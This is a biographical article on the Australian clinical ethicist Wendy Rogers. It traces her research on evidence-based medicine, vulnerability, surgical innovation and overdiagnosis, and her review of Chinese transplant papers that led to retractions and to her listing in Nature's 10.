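# Wendy A. Rogers: the career of an Australian clinical ethicist

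## From general practice to medical ethics, 1983 to 2008

Wendy Rogers (born 1957) is an Australian doctor and philosopher who became Distinguished Professor of Clinical Ethics at Macquarie University in Sydney. She began as a general practitioner, studied philosophy part time, and moved into full-time academic work at about forty. Her best-known work is a 2019 study of Chinese transplant research, for which the journal *Nature* named her one of ten people who mattered in science that year. She has since written on artificial intelligence in healthcare. She shares her name with an American psychologist who studies ageing and technology, and with a politician in Arizona.

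Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health policy and the life sciences. Clinical ethics is the part that deals with patient care and clinicians' decisions, such as whether to stop a treatment that no longer helps. Feminist bioethicists attend to power and social position, and to the effects of medicine on women and disadvantaged groups. In evidence-based medicine (EBM), the subject of much of Rogers's early work, doctors base treatment on the best available research and rank controlled trials highly. The usual definition comes from the physician David Sackett. *Health care as a universal right* quotes it as "the conscientious, explicit and judicious use of current best evidence" in deciding on a patient's care. Sackett also expected doctors to combine that evidence with their clinical expertise.

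### Training and first studies

Rogers earned her degrees in Adelaide at Flinders University, which lists a medical degree in 1983, an honours arts degree in 1995 and a PhD in 1998. In an interview with Macquarie University, she said she worked part time as a GP while studying philosophy and English literature, and realised that medical ethics would let her combine medicine and philosophy.

Her doctoral thesis, *The moral landscape of general practice*, was about the ethics of everyday family medicine. Two articles she published in the next few years best show its questions and method. In both, she interviewed working GPs and compared their answers with a textbook principle of medical ethics.

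*Beneficence in general practice* (1999) examines the doctor's duty to act for the patient's good. A common worry is that this duty allows doctors to decide for patients who supposedly cannot understand their own illness. Rogers interviewed 21 GPs and 17 patients in one region of South Australia. The patients claimed expertise in the circumstances of their own lives, which they saw as complementing the GP's scientific knowledge. The GPs named experience as the most important source of their own expertise. Depending on the patient and the problem, the GP either took responsibility for a decision or only gave advice. Rogers concluded that doctors did good by recognising what each side knew, and did not need to presume that patients were weak or uncomprehending.

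In *Whose autonomy?*, Rogers (2002) turned to respect for patients' choices. She asked 21 South Australian GPs, possibly the same ones, about four matters in the care of low back pain, and classed each attitude as respecting autonomy, controlling, or in between. Most GPs accepted the patient's choice about complementary therapies but were controlling about painkillers. They divided evenly on time off work. Controlling doctors yielded somewhat when a patient asked for an X-ray. Individual doctors were inconsistent across these matters, so a GP's general belief in autonomy was a poor guide to how that GP would respond to a particular request. The study included too few doctors, all from one state, to show how common each attitude was.

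After her PhD, Rogers spent two years at the University of Edinburgh. According to the Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre at Oxford, she was in Edinburgh on a postdoctoral fellowship from the National Health and Medical Research Council, Australia's main public funder of medical research. During those years she joined an international team working on the ethics of EBM. She had just heard GPs put experience first, and advocates of EBM wanted doctors to rely less on experience and more on trials, so the subject was a natural one for her.

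### The critique of evidence-based medicine

In evidence-based medicine (EBM), researchers run trials, and reviewers then gather the trials on a question under fixed rules to produce a systematic review, often pooling the numbers in a meta-analysis. A committee turns the result into a guideline for doctors, and governments use the same evidence to decide which treatments to fund. In the 2005 chapter *Evidence based medicine and equity*, Rogers found an implicit promise of fairness in this arrangement. Strictly standardised methods should leave little room for discrimination, and the findings should help health systems distribute effective treatments fairly.

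She had examined that promise in several papers the year before. She explains her reasoning most fully in Rogers (2004), *Does Evidence-Based Medicine Offer Fair Benefits for All?*, where she distinguishes fair procedures from fair outcomes and finds problems with both.

The problems begin with the choice of what to study. The pharmaceutical industry was the largest single funder of health research, and companies want research that leads to profitable products. Existing research also attracts more research on the same diseases. Funders increasingly required an EBM review before paying for a new treatment, and these reviews depend on existing trials, so well-studied diseases had an advantage over neglected ones.

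Recruitment narrows the evidence further, because trial participants tend to resemble one another and researchers enrol too few people who are poor, old or ill with several diseases. Rogers took from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young the point that impartial rules do not produce impartial results among people with very unequal power and resources. For example, someone who cannot leave work will not join a trial that requires weekday visits to a city hospital, even if it is formally open to everyone. Rogers did not accuse hospitals and universities of meaning to exclude anyone.

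A trial result from fairly healthy people of sixty may not hold for a woman of 85 who takes six other medicines, and her doctor may have no better trial to consult. Reviewers cannot fill this gap because they can only combine existing trials. The complaint was still being made in 2025, when Mitchell, Hagan and colleagues described an "inverse research law" in *Evidence-biased medicine?*, by which groups at higher risk of ill health are under-represented in medical research.

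Guidelines also require value judgements, because evidence alone does not settle what they should recommend. The members of a guideline group must decide, for example, what counts as a rare complication and how many treatment options a doctor should offer. Disadvantaged patients are seldom members, so the group may recommend a treatment that these patients cannot afford or keep up.

On outcomes, Rogers objected to EBM's standard for allocating treatment, capacity to benefit. A patient qualifies if research shows that the treatment works for the condition. The standard takes no account of how serious the condition is or how ill the patient already was, so people with grave but little-studied diseases can lose out to people with milder, better-studied ones. Some governments had also guaranteed newly proven treatments nationwide without providing the money, and health services had cut established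 programmes to pay for them.

In *Evidence-based medicine and women* (2004), Rogers applied the same analysis to women. She argued that biases against them enter when researchers produce evidence, when reviewers analyse and combine it, and when doctors apply it through guidelines. Her broadest criticism, made both there and in *Evidence based medicine and justice* (2004), was that most of the research behind EBM treats illness as a biological fault in an individual, and so draws attention away from the social conditions that make people ill. She thought action on these conditions might help people with the worst health far more than another proven treatment would.

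Rogers admitted that the claims about outcomes were hard to prove because much of the necessary data did not exist, and her examples were mixed. EBM guidelines had improved African Americans' access to kidney dialysis, but doctors were still undertreating women, old people and African Americans for heart disease, despite a large body of research on it. The heart disease example shows that good evidence does not guarantee fair treatment, but it is weaker as a criticism of EBM, since a doctor who withholds a proven treatment is failing to practise EBM. Rogers wanted researchers to remove barriers to taking part in studies, funders to pay for studies of disadvantaged groups, and health services to audit who actually received new treatments.

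When the Australian Institute of Policy and Science (AIPS) marked Rogers's 2004 Tall Poppy award, a prize for younger scientists, it credited her work with leading to a critique of the assumption that better evidence gives patients more power to choose by showing them what works. The assumption can fail partly because a guideline group may have already settled which options are worth offering, and so made some of the patient's choices before the consultation starts. A doctor with a guideline also has stronger grounds for overruling a patient than a doctor with only a habit.

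Later research gives this some support. For *Evidence-based medicine and patient choice*, researchers interviewed health professionals who treated heart failure and watched consultations at a clinic in northern England. The clinicians agreed that patients' preferences should count, yet the clinic's evidence-based protocol did much to shape what they discussed and how. The researchers concluded that EBM had reinforced professional authority, though they observed only one clinic. *Six 'biases' against patients and carers in evidence-based medicine* (Greenhalgh, Snow and colleagues, 2015) lists inattention to power imbalances among six ways EBM may devalue what patients want, and proposes to correct it by involving patients in research.

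The strongest defence of EBM is also a moral one. Kenneth Goodman made it in *Ethics and evidence-based medicine* (2003), which Rogers reviewed in *EBM — a moral imperative* (2004). Goodman argued that doctors constantly make decisions under uncertainty and that a wrong decision can do serious harm. Because evidence reduces the uncertainty, a doctor who neglects it exposes patients to avoidable risk and deserves blame. Such a doctor's patients, he wrote, are "no longer seeing a physician, but visiting a museum". He knew that many studies are flawed, that journals favour some results over others and that methods of combining studies have defects, but he took these as reasons to improve research and saw no case for going back to unaided judgement.

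Rogers called the book thoughtful but found one weakness in its reasoning, Goodman's lack of evidence that using EBM leads to better outcomes for patients. She did not want to abandon EBM either, and described it as a tool whose effects depend on its users. Goodman's reply meets most of her objections. If trials leave out old people, for example, researchers can run trials that include them. The reply is weaker against her complaint about social causes, because better drug trials would still test only drugs. A defender of EBM could answer that researchers can test social programmes as well, and that nobody offered EBM as a complete health policy.

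### Teaching and joint work at Flinders

Rogers returned to Flinders as a research fellow and then led the medical school's teaching of ethics, law and professionalism for five years, until she left for Macquarie in 2009. Her profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, lists a national teaching award from the Carrick Institute in 2007. She also co-coordinated the International Network on Feminist Approaches to Bioethics from 2006 to 2008, according to the author note on The Portobello Bookshop's page for *Practical Ethics for General Practice*.

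She wrote that textbook with Annette Braunack-Mayer, who taught medical and public health ethics at the University of Adelaide. Braunack-Mayer had finished her thesis on GPs, *General practitioners doing ethics*, in 1998, the same year Rogers finished hers. They drew up the textbook's list of contents in discussions with GPs, GP trainers and trainees, and took their examples from general practice. Oxford University Press published the book in 2004 and a second edition in 2009.

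Two other colleagues from these years worked with Rogers again. Heather Draper, then at the University of Birmingham in England, later wrote with her about healthcare AI. The bioethicist Angela Ballantyne co-wrote the study of Chinese transplant papers.

Rogers and Draper (2003), in *The ethics of confidentiality in medical ethics*, examined their own profession's use of real patients' stories in teaching and writing. Ethicists often use these stories without the patients' consent, although clinical journals require consent for publishing a case. Rogers and Draper explained that consent can be hard to get because many of the patients lack the capacity to give it, it may be unclear who else could, and the ethicist often has no contact with the people involved. They defended the practice on grounds of public interest and called for discussion of the rules that should govern it.

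In *Is sex-selective abortion morally justified and should it be prohibited?*, Rogers, Ballantyne and Draper (2007) argued that sex-selective abortion, which in practice usually means aborting a female fetus because the family wants a son, is not justified and that governments should ban it and enforce the ban. They rejected the usual defence, which appeals to the woman's autonomy, arguing that where the preference for sons is strong, her decision is not autonomous on either a narrow or a broad account. A narrow account typically asks whether a choice is informed and free of coercion, while a broad one also considers the social conditions that shaped it. They also argued that the practice causes harm beyond the individual woman by continuing discrimination against women, damaging families and social networks, and increasing violence against women.

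Rogers and her co-authors did not think a ban would be enough, and proposed ways to weaken the preference for sons. One was to warn families that a shortage of women means too few brides, and too few daughters-in-law to look after ageing parents. They were uneasy about this because it suggests that women exist to be wives and carers. The argument from autonomy also has a difficulty, because if a woman's family is pressing her to have a son, a ban takes away one of her options and leaves the pressure in place. The case for a ban therefore rests more on the wider harms, and on whether a ban would reduce them.

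Rogers had argued in 2004 that bias against women enters the production of research, and a familiar form of that claim is that researchers leave women out of their studies. In the last of these joint papers, *Exclusion of women from clinical research*, Rogers and Ballantyne (2008) checked whether this was happening in Australia. They sampled 400 clinical studies with only Australian participants, 100 for each year from 2003 to 2006, with the 2006 sample ending in May. They recorded the numbers of men and women in each study and whether the researchers had analysed or reported results by sex.

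| What Rogers and Ballantyne counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants in all 400 studies | 546,824, of whom 73% were female |
| Studies with women only | 78 |
| Studies with men only | 36 |
| Female share in the 286 mixed studies | 56% |
| Single-sex studies with a biological reason for excluding the other sex | 62% of 114 |
| Studies of 30 or more people with adjustment or subgroup analysis by sex | 28% |
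| Studies of 30 or more people with results reported by sex | 7% |

They found no routine exclusion of women. Women were a majority even in mixed studies, at 56%. The overall figure of 73% overstates their representation because it includes the 78 women-only studies, which must have held more than a third of all participants to raise the share that far. Some researchers had left out men or women for no apparent reason.

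The weakness was in the analysis. In nearly three-quarters of the studies with 30 or more participants, researchers published neither an overall result adjusted for sex nor separate results for men and women. A doctor reading such a study learns that women took part but not whether the treatment worked as well for them as for the men. Merone, Tsey and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, still object that researchers have historically centred on men and generalised the results to women. The Australian count weakens the first claim, at least for the years it covers, but does little to weaken the second. Rogers and Ballantyne counted only by sex, so their figures do not test her earlier claims about people who are poor, old or ill with several diseases.

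## Macquarie University and work on vulnerability, surgery and overdiagnosis, 2009 to 2018

In 2009 Rogers took up a joint appointment at Macquarie between the Philosophy Department and the Australian School of Advanced Medicine, the university's medical school. She taught clinical ethics in both, and over the next decade she worked with surgeons and screening researchers as well as philosophers. In 2014 she also won a Future Fellowship, an Australian Research Council grant for mid-career researchers. The Ethox Centre dates its start to June 2014, though some profiles wrongly give 2009, the year she arrived at Macquarie. The fellowship gave her time for her own research on how disease is defined, and what happens when doctors widen the definition to include people whose health is not impaired.

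### Vulnerability

Ethics committees have long given special protection to "vulnerable" groups. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on humans, named racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people in institutions. In *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) complained that bioethicists used the word constantly without working out who was vulnerable or what anyone owed them. Catriona Mackenzie was a philosopher at Macquarie. Susan Dodds, also a philosopher, later became a professor at La Trobe University in Melbourne.

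They started from the common definition of vulnerability, a raised risk of harm or a reduced ability to protect oneself from it, and tied it to need. A person is vulnerable if she could suffer serious harm because a vital need goes unmet. Everyone is vulnerable in this sense, since everyone has a body and depends on other people. Some people are more than ordinarily vulnerable because they already have a need they cannot meet without help.

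Rogers and her two co-authors distinguished three overlapping kinds of vulnerability by source. Inherent vulnerability comes from the body and from dependence on others, and varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A flood may force an insured family in a rich country out of its home for a few weeks but permanently ruin a family in a poor country. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or prejudiced relationships and from unjust institutions, including policies meant to help.

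A hypothetical patient with a severe intellectual disability lives with her sister in a country town. She needs help to eat, wash and take her medicines, which is an inherent vulnerability. She is also situationally vulnerable, because the nearest respite service is three hours away and nobody can take over if her sister falls ill. If a disability scheme then cuts her paid support on the assumption that her sister will do the work, it creates a pathogenic vulnerability for both women. Rogers and colleagues made much the same complaint about a 2011 plan for national disability insurance from the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body. They approved of most of the plan, but objected that assessors would take account of unpaid family care, which the commission called "natural supports", when deciding how much help to fund.

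Inherent and situational vulnerability create duties to support people who already have an unmet need and to reduce the risk that avoidable needs will arise. Services therefore owe this patient daily care now, and a back-up carer before her sister falls ill. Those who help her should also try to give her more control over her life by involving her in decisions as far as she can take part. When vulnerability is pathogenic, the obvious remedy is to change the policy or relationship that causes it.

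The emphasis on control separates their account from that of the political philosopher Robert Goodin, on whom they drew heavily. Goodin held that the more one person's interests depend on another's choices, the greater the other's duty to protect those interests. Rogers and her co-authors thought a duty of protection alone would invite paternalism. They preferred relational theories of autonomy, which hold that people need social support to develop and keep the ability to run their own lives. They also rejected Goodin's view that it makes no difference how someone came to be vulnerable.

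A common objection to the concept of vulnerability is that the label stereotypes people. A committee that calls all pregnant women or all old people vulnerable may treat them as unable to decide for themselves and keep them out of research, which leaves their doctors with less evidence. Rogers had complained about the same gap in the evidence in 2004. She and her co-authors accepted the objection to labelling whole groups, and asked instead what puts a particular person at risk, and of what. They also hoped that people who recognised their own vulnerability would respond to others with solidarity and find dependence less humiliating.

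Their main example of a damaging label was the Northern Territory Emergency Response of 2007. After an inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children, the federal government sent more police to remote communities, restricted alcohol and controlled how families spent their welfare payments. It suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act to do so. Some communities welcomed some of the measures, but the government had largely left them out of its decisions. Its review board reported that Aboriginal people were intensely angry that the government had singled them out by race, and found that resistance to the intervention had made the measures less effective. Rogers and her co-authors concluded that a policy meant to protect children had made Aboriginal people more vulnerable to legal penalties and official intrusion, often with little evidence that this reduced abuse.

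The answer to the stereotyping objection works better for a doctor with one patient than for a government, which has to allocate money by category. Rogers and her co-authors also left open whether vulnerability itself creates duties or only draws attention to duties based on something else, such as justice. If it only draws attention to them, a sceptic could drop the word and talk about need and injustice directly. The idea of pathogenic vulnerability would still be worth keeping, because it gives policymakers a reason to check whether their help is doing harm.

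### When is an operation new?

Surgeons adapt their technique to each patient, so some departure from routine is normal, but some departures are large enough to carry risks that nobody has measured. *Eliminating 'innovation'?*, from NIHR Bristol BRC, a research centre in England, gives the example of surgical mesh, which has left some patients in lifelong discomfort. In Australia, surgeons often decide whether a new procedure counts as research and so needs ethical review. In a 2012 article listed on PhilPeople, Jane Johnson and Rogers described four ethical problems with innovative surgery: harm to patients, weakened consent, unfair use of resources and conflicts of interest.

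Hospitals need to be able to identify new operations in order to oversee them. In *Identifying surgical innovation* (2014), Rogers, Lotz and colleagues asked 18 Australian surgeons how they told an innovation from an ordinary variation. The surgeons had no uniform view, but between them they mentioned five features: novelty, degree of change, level of risk, impact, and the need for formal processes. They also did not agree on where innovation ends and research begins.

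Rogers led a larger project on surgical innovation from 2012 to 2015. Her team used the interviews and the existing literature to develop a definition and a checklist. Katrina Hutchison, Rogers and others published both in *Getting clearer about surgical innovation* (2015), after taking comments from surgeons, other health professionals and policymakers. Their definition separates innovations from mere variations and from the introduction of an established procedure somewhere new. They based it on newness and degree of change, which a hospital can judge before the operation.

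The checklist became the Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool. Before surgery, staff answer yes-or-no questions about whether the technique or device is established, and whether surgeons already use it for this kind of patient, condition and part of the body. A single "no" flags the operation. For example, a surgeon might plan to use a familiar technique on a child when colleagues have used it only on adults. Staff would answer "no" to the question about age, and the hospital could then arrange extra support or supervision. The tool also flags an operation that is routine elsewhere but new to this surgeon or hospital, because inexperience can endanger patients too. The hospital still has to look more closely at a flagged operation and decide whether it is an innovation.

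Rogers co-wrote *Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool (MSIIT)* (Blakely, Selwood and colleagues, 2016), a plan to test the checklist, which nobody had yet tried in practice. The researchers planned to work in one public and one private hospital in New South Wales. They would first use interviews, focus groups and a survey to ask staff whether the checklist was clear. Each hospital would then use it for six weeks or 100 operations, whichever came first. At least two members of the surgical team would fill it in separately for every operation, so that the researchers could see how often they agreed. The researchers would also compare the results with the hospital's existing records of new procedures.

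The researchers expected to finish by December 2017. *Is this a new procedure or a variation?* (2018), a poster presented at a conference in Brisbane in October 2018, described usability testing of a surgical innovation checklist. In their 2016 plan, Blakely and colleagues did not set out to learn whether the tool made surgery safer, and they acknowledged that it might miss changes a surgeon makes during an operation. They also had no accepted standard of innovation to check it against.

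In *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation*, Birchley, Ives and colleagues (2019) praised the research behind the tool but made four criticisms of the tool itself. They argued that its definition explains little, because "new" is nearly a synonym for "innovative", and that newness is subjective, so a surgeon who wants to avoid scrutiny can easily argue that a procedure isn't new. In their view, the questions are also so broad that they flag many routine cases, which the surgeon must then sort out. They added that surgeons, who may have conflicts of interest, are poor judges of their own work.

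The complaint about false alarms is the easiest to answer, since Hutchison, Rogers and their co-authors made the tool broad on purpose and an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed danger. Having several staff answer separately would help counter self-interest, although Birchley and colleagues doubted that junior staff would contradict a senior surgeon. Subjectivity is harder to address. Birchley and colleagues examined 72 sources and concluded that regulators should give up the word "innovation" and look for objective signs of risk instead. Such signs would be harder to dispute, but people would first have to agree on them, so a hospital could start sooner with a checklist.

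Rogers later studied whether the sales representatives of device companies, who often attend operations, encourage surgeons to adopt devices before there is evidence that the devices are safe and effective. The IDEAL Collaboration, an international group that works on evaluating surgery, describes the project in its profile *Wendy Rogers*.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a condition that would not have harmed the person if it had gone undetected. It differs from a false alarm because the patient does have the abnormality. For example, Carter, Rogers and colleagues reported in *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition* (2015) that thyroid cancer diagnoses in the United States rose from 3.6 per 100,000 people in 1973 to 11.6 in 2009, as doctors began to find tumours as small as 2 millimetres with ultrasound. Surgeons removed many more thyroids, but the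 death rate stayed the same, which suggests that many of the extra cancers were harmless.

Stacy Carter, who led that article, was then an associate professor at the University of Sydney's Centre for Values, Ethics and the Law in Medicine, and later moved to the University of Wollongong. The article grew out of a 2014 conference in Oxford where she and Rogers spoke on how to define overdiagnosis. They and their co-authors wanted campaigners to call the general problem "too much medicine", so that researchers could keep "overdiagnosis" for something narrow enough to measure. Carter and Rogers have since worked together on healthcare AI.

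Rogers and Mintzker (2016), in *Getting clearer on overdiagnosis*, divided the narrow concept of overdiagnosis into two kinds. In misclassification overdiagnosis, the threshold for a disease includes many people who have no harmful disease. Their example is chronic kidney disease, which doctors diagnose from laboratory measurements. In maldetection overdiagnosis, doctors have an excellent test for the disease but cannot yet tell harmful cases from harmless ones. In thyroid cancer, for example, a pathologist can confirm that the cells are malignant without knowing whether the tumour will ever cause trouble. An expert committee can reduce misclassification by moving a threshold, but maldetection will continue until researchers learn to predict which tumours will grow or doctors look for fewer of them.

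Moving a threshold raises the question of what makes something a disease, which was the subject of her fellowship. The philosopher Christopher Boorse had proposed that diseases are disturbances of normal biological function, which scientists can identify without value judgements. In a 2017 article, Rogers, Jenny Doust and Mary Jean Walker tested this account against polycystic ovary syndrome, chronic kidney disease and heart attack, and found that it gave too little guidance on where to set the threshold for diagnosis. Function often declines gradually, but a diagnosis requires a cut-off. If biology does not fix the cut-off, a committee has to choose it, and can reasonably consider who gains and who loses.

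Screening also helps some people and harms others. In an example with invented numbers, a service screens 1,000 women for twenty years. Four of them avoid dying of breast cancer, and twelve are treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Nobody can tell which women are which. If the service screened less often, it might treat six women needlessly instead of twelve, but save three lives instead of four. Either policy lowers the risk for some women and raises it for others.

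Governments usually settle such questions by adding up benefits and harms across the population. Carter (2017) had used a familiar thought experiment to show why a total may not be enough. Almost everyone thinks it wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy passer-by and use the organs to save five patients, although more people would survive. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) looked for a better test in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*. Vikki Entwistle was a professor of biomedical ethics in Singapore who had worked with Rogers on thyroid cancer. The paper opens with Russian roulette. Someone who fires the gun at an unsuspecting stranger seems to wrong the stranger even if the chamber is empty, yet it is hard to work out from the main moral theories how much risk is too much.

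Rogers, Entwistle and Carter took their test from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk. He allows an exception if the risk is part of a social practice that aims at justice and works to the person's advantage, she actually accepts it, and she has as much influence over her exposure as everyone else can have. They applied these conditions to an ideal, free breast screening service, a company that sells genome tests, and a guideline that lowers the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure.

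| Hansson's condition | Breast screening | Genome testing | Blood pressure guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at justice | Yes, in principle | No | No, on balance |
| Works to the person's advantage | Unclear | Unclear | No, on balance |
| The person accepts the risk | No | Unclear | No |
| Equal influence over the risk | No | No | No |

None of the three passed. Many women attend breast screening, but few know about overdiagnosis, so their attendance does not show that they accept the risk. The guideline did worst, because about 80% of the people it newly labelled would get no extra protection from heart disease and stroke, and about 9% would benefit on balance.

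Rogers and colleagues thought it inadequate for doctors to explain the risk of overdiagnosis and let each patient choose, partly because the facts are so uncertain. Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening ranged from 10% to 50%. They also thought it unfair to leave patients to work through evidence that experts dispute, often under social pressure to attend screening.

The authors had doubts about Hansson's test. He does not say whether a practice must meet every condition, or meet it fully. His own example of an acceptable risk is driving, but drivers have little formal say over traffic rules either. Failing a condition that driving may also fail is a weak reason to condemn breast screening. The case against the guideline is much stronger, because most of the people it affects bear a burden without benefiting. The authors concluded cautiously that at least some preventive practices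 are unjustified.

In another 2019 article, Rogers connected her work on vulnerability and overdiagnosis by calling breast cancer overdiagnosis a pathogenic vulnerability. Screening programmes are meant to protect women from cancer, but they harm some of those who take part.

### Policy service and the 2019 ethics award

Rogers also served on the Australian Health Ethics Committee, which advises the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), and on a clinical ethics panel in New South Wales. According to a biography from Osaka University, her research has informed policy on organ donation and surgical innovation in Australia and abroad.

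On 13 March 2019 Rogers received the NHMRC's Ethics Award in Canberra. The council gives it every two years for contributions to high ethical standards in health and medical research. The judges consider new ethical policy, leadership in setting standards, and service beyond the normal duties of an ethics committee member, according to *Prof Wendy Rogers receives NHRMRC Ethics Award*, published by the International Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China (ETAC). Rogers chaired the campaign group's advisory committee while she studied Chinese transplant papers. In Macquarie University's *Snapped on (and off) campus* (2019), she said the award recognised her "long-term contributions to policy and ethical guidance in Australia", and named organ donation and human research ethics among the topics.

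## The study of Chinese transplant papers and Nature's 10, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, during her fellowship on the definition of disease, Rogers went to a conference and saw *Hard to Believe*, a documentary about the alleged killing of Chinese prisoners of conscience for their organs. The film's makers, Swoop Films, describe the screening as one of the main reasons she moved beyond research into activism, in *Wendy Rogers, a Renowned Transplant Ethicist Makes "Nature's" Top Ten List*. "It was something I should have known about, but didn't," she told Flinders University. She later established and chaired ETAC's International Advisory Committee, according to the university's *Championing the rights of the silent* (2020). She now campaigned on a subject she also studied, and she declared the connection in her articles.

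Chinese officials acknowledged in 2005 that the country's transplant system relied on organs from prisoners sentenced to death. A pilot programme for volunteer deceased donors began in 2010, and officials announced that hospitals would stop using executed prisoners' organs on 1 January 2015. International standards forbid using these organs because a prisoner awaiting execution cannot give valid consent. A more serious allegation is that the authorities kill prisoners of conscience, whom no court has condemned to death, to supply transplants. Many of the alleged victims practised Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government persecutes, and more recent concern has centred on Uyghur Muslims.

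### The liver journal case

In 2016 the journal *Liver International* published a study of 564 liver transplants at Zhejiang University's First Affiliated Hospital between April 2010 and October 2014. The surgeons wrote that all the organs came from donors whose hearts had stopped, and none from executed prisoners. Rogers and two other academics wrote to the journal asking it to retract the paper.

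Quartz's *A Chinese medical study is being retracted* reports her calculation. American surgeons obtained a usable liver from only about 30% of donors of this kind. At that rate, the Chinese hospital would have needed 1,880 donors. China had reported 2,326 voluntary donations nationwide from 2011 to 2014, so this one hospital would have received about four-fifths of them, even though the country had no national system for moving organs quickly.

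The weak point of the calculation is the 30% figure, which may be too low because Chinese surgeons may have accepted livers that Americans would have refused. But even if every donor had supplied a usable liver, the hospital would have needed 564 donors, nearly a quarter of the national total. The calculation did not show where any particular liver came from, but it gave the editor good reason to ask for records.

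The editor, Mario Mondelli, gave the hospital until 3 February 2017 to provide evidence. When it did not reply, he announced that he would retract the paper. The surgeons denied using prisoners' organs, and the journal banned the lead author for life, according to Medical Brief's *Journal retracts organ study over executed Chinese prisoners concerns*.

That month, in *China says it has stopped harvesting organs, but evidence belies its claim*, Rogers pointed to an earlier paper by the study's senior author, Zheng Shusen, which reported 46 emergency liver transplants between 2000 and 2004, all within three days of the patient's arrival at hospital. Rogers took the speed as a sign that organs were plentiful at short notice. She also reported that Huang Jiefu, who chaired China's national transplant committee, had just admitted at a Vatican meeting that transplants of prisoners' organs still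 occurred, which he blamed on the country's size.

Critics had been less successful with the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which had published a paper in 2015 welcoming the Chinese ban. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, reported in *Is China using organs from executed prisoners?* that the journal refused to retract it. The journal asked the authors for a long correction instead, and printed a rebuttal in 2016.

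### The 2019 review

Rogers then turned from single papers to the published research as a whole. In February 2019 she published a scoping review in *BMJ Open*. A scoping review is a systematic search of published studies that maps what they report without pooling their results. Her co-authors included Ballantyne; Blakely, who had led the plan to test the surgical checklist; and Matthew Robertson, a doctoral student at the Australian National University.

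Rogers and her colleagues wanted to know whether transplant papers from China met three professional standards for publication. The research must not use any material from executed prisoners, an ethics committee must have approved it, and the organ donors must have consented.

The team searched Medline, Scopus and Embase for papers from January 2000 to April 2017. They included papers that appeared in peer-reviewed English-language journals and reported outcomes for people who had received a heart, liver or lung in mainland China. This excluded kidney transplants and everything published in Chinese. They found 445 papers, covering 85,477 transplants. Team members trained to a common standard, then extracted the data separately.

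| What the paper should report | Papers that reported it | Papers that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Whether organs came from executed prisoners | 33 | 412 (92.5%) |
| Consent of the organ donors | 6 | 439 (99%) |
| Approval by an ethics committee | 324 (73%) | 121 |

Most researchers evidently knew that journals expected a statement about ethics. However, a committee that approves a study of transplant patients may consider only those patients, and not the people whose organs they received.

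Among the few papers whose authors denied using prisoners' organs, 19 included transplants from before 2010, 2,688 in all. In *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?*, published in The Medical Republic, Rogers and Robertson wrote that they did not believe these denials because the donors were described as volunteers, and China had no programme for volunteer deceased donors until the 2010 pilot. They thought it reasonable to assume that the organs may have come from prisoners. If so, more than half of the 33 papers that addressed the question gave an unreliable answer.

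The case against the other 412 papers is less direct because their authors made no claim that anyone could check. A researcher may leave out the source of an organ because the donor was a prisoner or because the journal never asked. In a paper about transplants in 2005, a deceased donor was very probably a prisoner, since the government said that prisoners supplied most organs. By 2016 there were volunteer donors, so leaving out the source is much weaker evidence that the donor was a prisoner. The evidence about prisoners of conscience is weaker still. Rogers and Robertson wrote that some papers might include data from people killed for their organs, but that this was "not verifiable in any particular case".

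Rogers and her colleagues nevertheless asked journals to retract the papers pending investigation of each one. They argued that the burden of proof lay with the researchers, because publication standards already required ethical sourcing and consent, and only the researchers and their hospitals could produce the records. Leaving the papers in place, they argued, would suggest that researchers could ignore the standards. They also proposed a moratorium on publishing clinical transplant research from China until an international summit had agreed on a policy.

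Journals usually investigate a paper before retracting it. They can also publish an expression of concern, which warns readers that the paper is in doubt without withdrawing it. An expression of concern would have suited the evidence better for many of the papers, at least until the authors had had a chance to reply. The journals were partly at fault, because *Transplantation* and the *American Journal of Transplantation* had published some of the papers despite their own policies against research on prisoners' organs. Rogers and Robertson wanted editors to ask about organ sources before publication, publish the answers, and reject papers if the answers were unsatisfactory.

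### The first retractions and Nature's 10

*PLOS ONE*, which had published 20 of the papers, and *Transplantation* were the first journals to act. Together they retracted 15 papers, according to ETAC's *Fifteen science papers retracted over suspicion authors used organs harvested from prisoners*, and both cited the review.

The *PLOS ONE* editors expected authors to support their statements about organ donors with documents. In *Retraction* (July 2019), the editors withdrew a paper on cancers that develop after liver transplants. The authors said that all the organs came from volunteers and objected to the decision, but sent no consent forms or ethics approval. The next month, in *Retraction* (August 2019), the editors withdrew a paper on predicting survival after a liver transplant. Its authors had stated in the original article that no organ came from an executed prisoner and that donors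 or their families had consented in writing, but they too sent no supporting documents.

A hepatitis C paper was a harder case. Its authors supplied donor consent forms and an ethics approval, but did not clarify where the organs came from or how the donors died. The first author replied that the team had studied only recipients and was not involved in donation or surgery. The editors also explained in *Retraction* (November 2019) that the ethics approval was dated after the researchers had begun recruiting patients. A journal can reasonably refuse research whose origins nobody can document. But a retraction on these grounds is a judgement about records and does not establish that any donor was a prisoner.

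In December 2019 *Nature* included Rogers in Nature's 10, its annual list of people with important roles in the year's science. The list also included the climate activist Greta Thunberg and John Martinis, who led Google's quantum hardware work. Leffman (2019), in *Greta Thunberg has been named one of this year's ten people*, summarised Rogers's entry as saying she had revealed evidence that some Chinese transplants might have taken place without the donors' consent. By then the two journals had retracted more than two dozen papers, according to ETAC's *Prof Wendy Rogers listed in Nature's top 10 who mattered in science*.

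People can appear on Nature's 10 for controversial actions as well as for discoveries. Rich Monastersky, *Nature*'s chief features editor, told Leffman that it was "not an award or a list of the most important people in science". A *Trending Science* article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, quotes the journal as saying that it is not a ranking either.

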